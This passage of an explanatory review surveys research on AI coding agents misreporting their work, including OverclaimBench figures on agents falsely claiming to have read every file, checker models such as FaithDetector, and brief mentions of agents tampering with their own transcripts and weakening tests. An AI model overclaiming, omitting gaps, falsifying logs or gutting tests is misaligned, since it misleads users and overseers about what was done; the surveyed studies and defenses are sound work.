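| Overstated success | 69.3% | Which of the required results, under which conditions, does the evidence establish? |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | What number, action or result is actually in the record? |
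| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Which check separates this cause from other possible ones? |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | Does the evidence concern this file and this version? |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. Overstated success is probably overrepresented, since users soon notice a feature that doesn't work but may never test an explanation. Users took an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with each problem.

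*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of objections per user message fell, but a growing share of objections involved inaccurate reports. That share could have grown without false reports becoming more common, if other problems declined faster.

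Many claims of completion have no supporting evidence. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 sessions in which one of them, an Intel employee, used GitHub Copilot for real work. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), the log contained no check between the edit and the completion mark.

They accepted much more than formal tests as a check, including running the changed program or opening the changed page in a browser. The figure depends on how well their software recognises such checks, and it fell from 65.2% to 57.8% as they improved the rules. But the software also counted failed checks. An item without a check may still be finished correctly, so 57.8% is not an error rate. Data from one developer using one product also can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

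Agents appear to do better when they have to state explicitly whether they have verified their work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted such a statement as supported only if a relevant check had run on the delivered files after the last change to the source code. Agents made unsupported claims in 22 of 510 runs (4%) with one set-up and 32 of 510 (6%) with another. An AI assistant reviewed the records, without independent human annotators. The rates are lower partly because the study counted only one claim per run, whereas a work report can contain many.

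### Did the agent read the files?

Rerunning code can't confirm a claim such as "I reviewed every file", which is about the agent's actions rather than the result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues published OverclaimBench, which tests claims of this kind. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The files in each task fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

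To measure reading, the researchers identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, even if the file was a thousand lines long. Seeing only the file's name in a folder didn't count. Reading by subagents did.

Agents failed to touch every file in 774 runs (67.9%). A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received each agent's final answer, any saved report and the list of untouched files, and sorted the incomplete runs into three groups. Suppose an agent has opened 80 of 100 files:

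- If it reports that it reviewed 80 files, the run is an admission.
- If it lists the problems it found without mentioning that it skipped files, the run is an omission.
- If it reports that it read all 100 files, the run is an overclaim.

The 774 incomplete runs comprised 152 admissions, 213 omissions and 409 overclaims. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims misleading, which makes 622 runs, or 80.4%. Treating omissions as misleading is reasonable here because the prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review. The next table gives the results for six models with 100 runs each.

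| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The ranking depends on what counts as misleading. Grok-4.6's reports contained the fewest explicit false claims, but they usually left out any mention of the files it had skipped. A reviewer who checks only the claims in a report would miss most of its gaps, so she also needs to compare the report with what she asked for.

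The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task. The next table shows how often the agents failed to report them.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the lines needed to recognise it had appeared in their tools' output, and 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, but they had warned the user that something might be missing. The 1.8 figure combines tasks of different difficulty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files.

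In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited dividing the work among subagents. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%, but the share of all reviews that did so fell from 46% to 31%.

The rates would probably be lower for ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks harder for that model than for others.

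### Using a model as the checker

Another model can check the report against the log faster than a person can, but it may not do so reliably. Advani tested five models on this task, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none had an AUC above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real success. The models tended to accept claims of success when the agent's closing message sounded confident. Giving them the full specification of the task hardly improved their results.

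Yang and colleagues had much better results with their checker, FaithDetector. It uses a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and has it identify the claims in a report, compare each one with the log and quote the evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error found in the disputed claims. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, and the plain prompt's was 80.42%. The published rates imply these counts for the 2,356 claims in the test:

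| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 | 42 of 1,872 |
| Plain prompt | 289 of 484 | 78 of 1,872 |

The detailed instructions reduced missed claims from 195 to 63 and also reduced false alarms. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a button to load more entries. FaithDetector flagged this claim and the plain prompt did not. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

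The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it left out claims that the records couldn't settle. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. They recommend the detector as an aid to reviewers, who would still check the evidence it quotes.

A model can reach the right verdict and still explain it wrongly. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave models records of checks to interpret. In one experiment, all 122 verdicts were right, but 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others went beyond what the models were authorised to conclude. OverclaimBench reduces this risk by using ordinary software to identify which files the agent touched, so the model judge only has to interpret the report. Reviewers can do the same whenever a program can establish what the agent did.

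### What logs and tests can miss

Logs often lack the entry that would settle a claim. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of their 395 disputed claims for this reason. A log may also record an attempt that failed. In the 45 sessions that Khan and K S examined, 40 of 3,548 requested edits had no record of success, so a reviewer who read only the requests would think the agent had made all of the edits. Companies may have good reason to withhold logs, since 16 of those sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access keys.

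An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. According to Smyth and colleagues, the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident expected someone to score their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. A reviewer who suspects tampering should rerun the tests on a machine the agent can't access.

An agent can also make a real test run meaningless by weakening the tests. Tiwari and colleagues simulated an agent that broke the code, replaced the failing test with an empty one and then recorded a successful run. Their system blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before and no person had approved the reduction. It stopped all nine kinds of cheating they tried, but they had designed both the cheating and the defences. A reviewer can guard against weakened tests by running the project's original tests on the agent's code.

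Even genuine tests can pass when the code is wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs for agents to fix. In one study, 12.75% of 251 fixes by an agent running GPT-4 were wrong but passed the tests. In another, an average of 7.8% of the fixes that had passed were wrong. The rates may differ for newer agents, but these wrong fixes passed because the tests were inadequate.

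*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in tests, which may never run the changed code or may run it without checking the behaviour that matters. It strengthens a test suite by creating plausible but wrong fixes that the existing tests accept, then writing new tests that reject them. A reviewer can do a quicker check by undoing the agent's fix and running the new test again. If the test still passes, it is no evidence that the fix works.

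A false report doesn't always mean the work is bad. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study correctly created four to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10. A reviewer should therefore judge the code and the report separately, which in this case would mean keeping the files and correcting the total in the project's records.

### When it matters who wrote the code

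If the only question is whether code works, and a good enough check exists, it doesn't matter who wrote the code. A test gives the same result whether a student, a maintainer or an agent wrote the program, but it covers only the inputs it includes.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a precise specification, written so that a computer can check each step. It can cover every possible input. The missing agent labels in Lu and colleagues' repository made it harder to tell who had written each part of their proof, but did not affect whether it was valid.

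A reviewer still has to read the specification. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting function always returns a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would also meet this specification. The specification must also require the result to contain exactly the same items as the input. The reviewer also has to confirm that the proof is about the submitted program and doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove.

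Tests and proofs cannot settle questions about licences. A function copied from a copyleft project passes the same tests as an original one, and chardet's users had to worry about its licence even if version 7.0.0 worked perfectly. A project that accepts an agent's code may therefore need to compare that code with known sources even after verifying that it works.

Origin also matters when the work is meant to assess someone. A teacher who sets a sorting exercise wants to know whether the student can write a sorting program, and even a perfect solution from a model doesn't show that.

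Accountability requires knowing who did the work and who approved it. Khan and K S propose that a project should be able to trace every version of a file to the agent, session and model that produced it, and to whoever gave the instruction. If the fix for the missing dates later corrupts customers' records, the maintainers will want to find the agent's other changes and learn who accepted them. Assay's rule that nobody may approve their own claims also depends on identity, because an agent using two names could review its own work.
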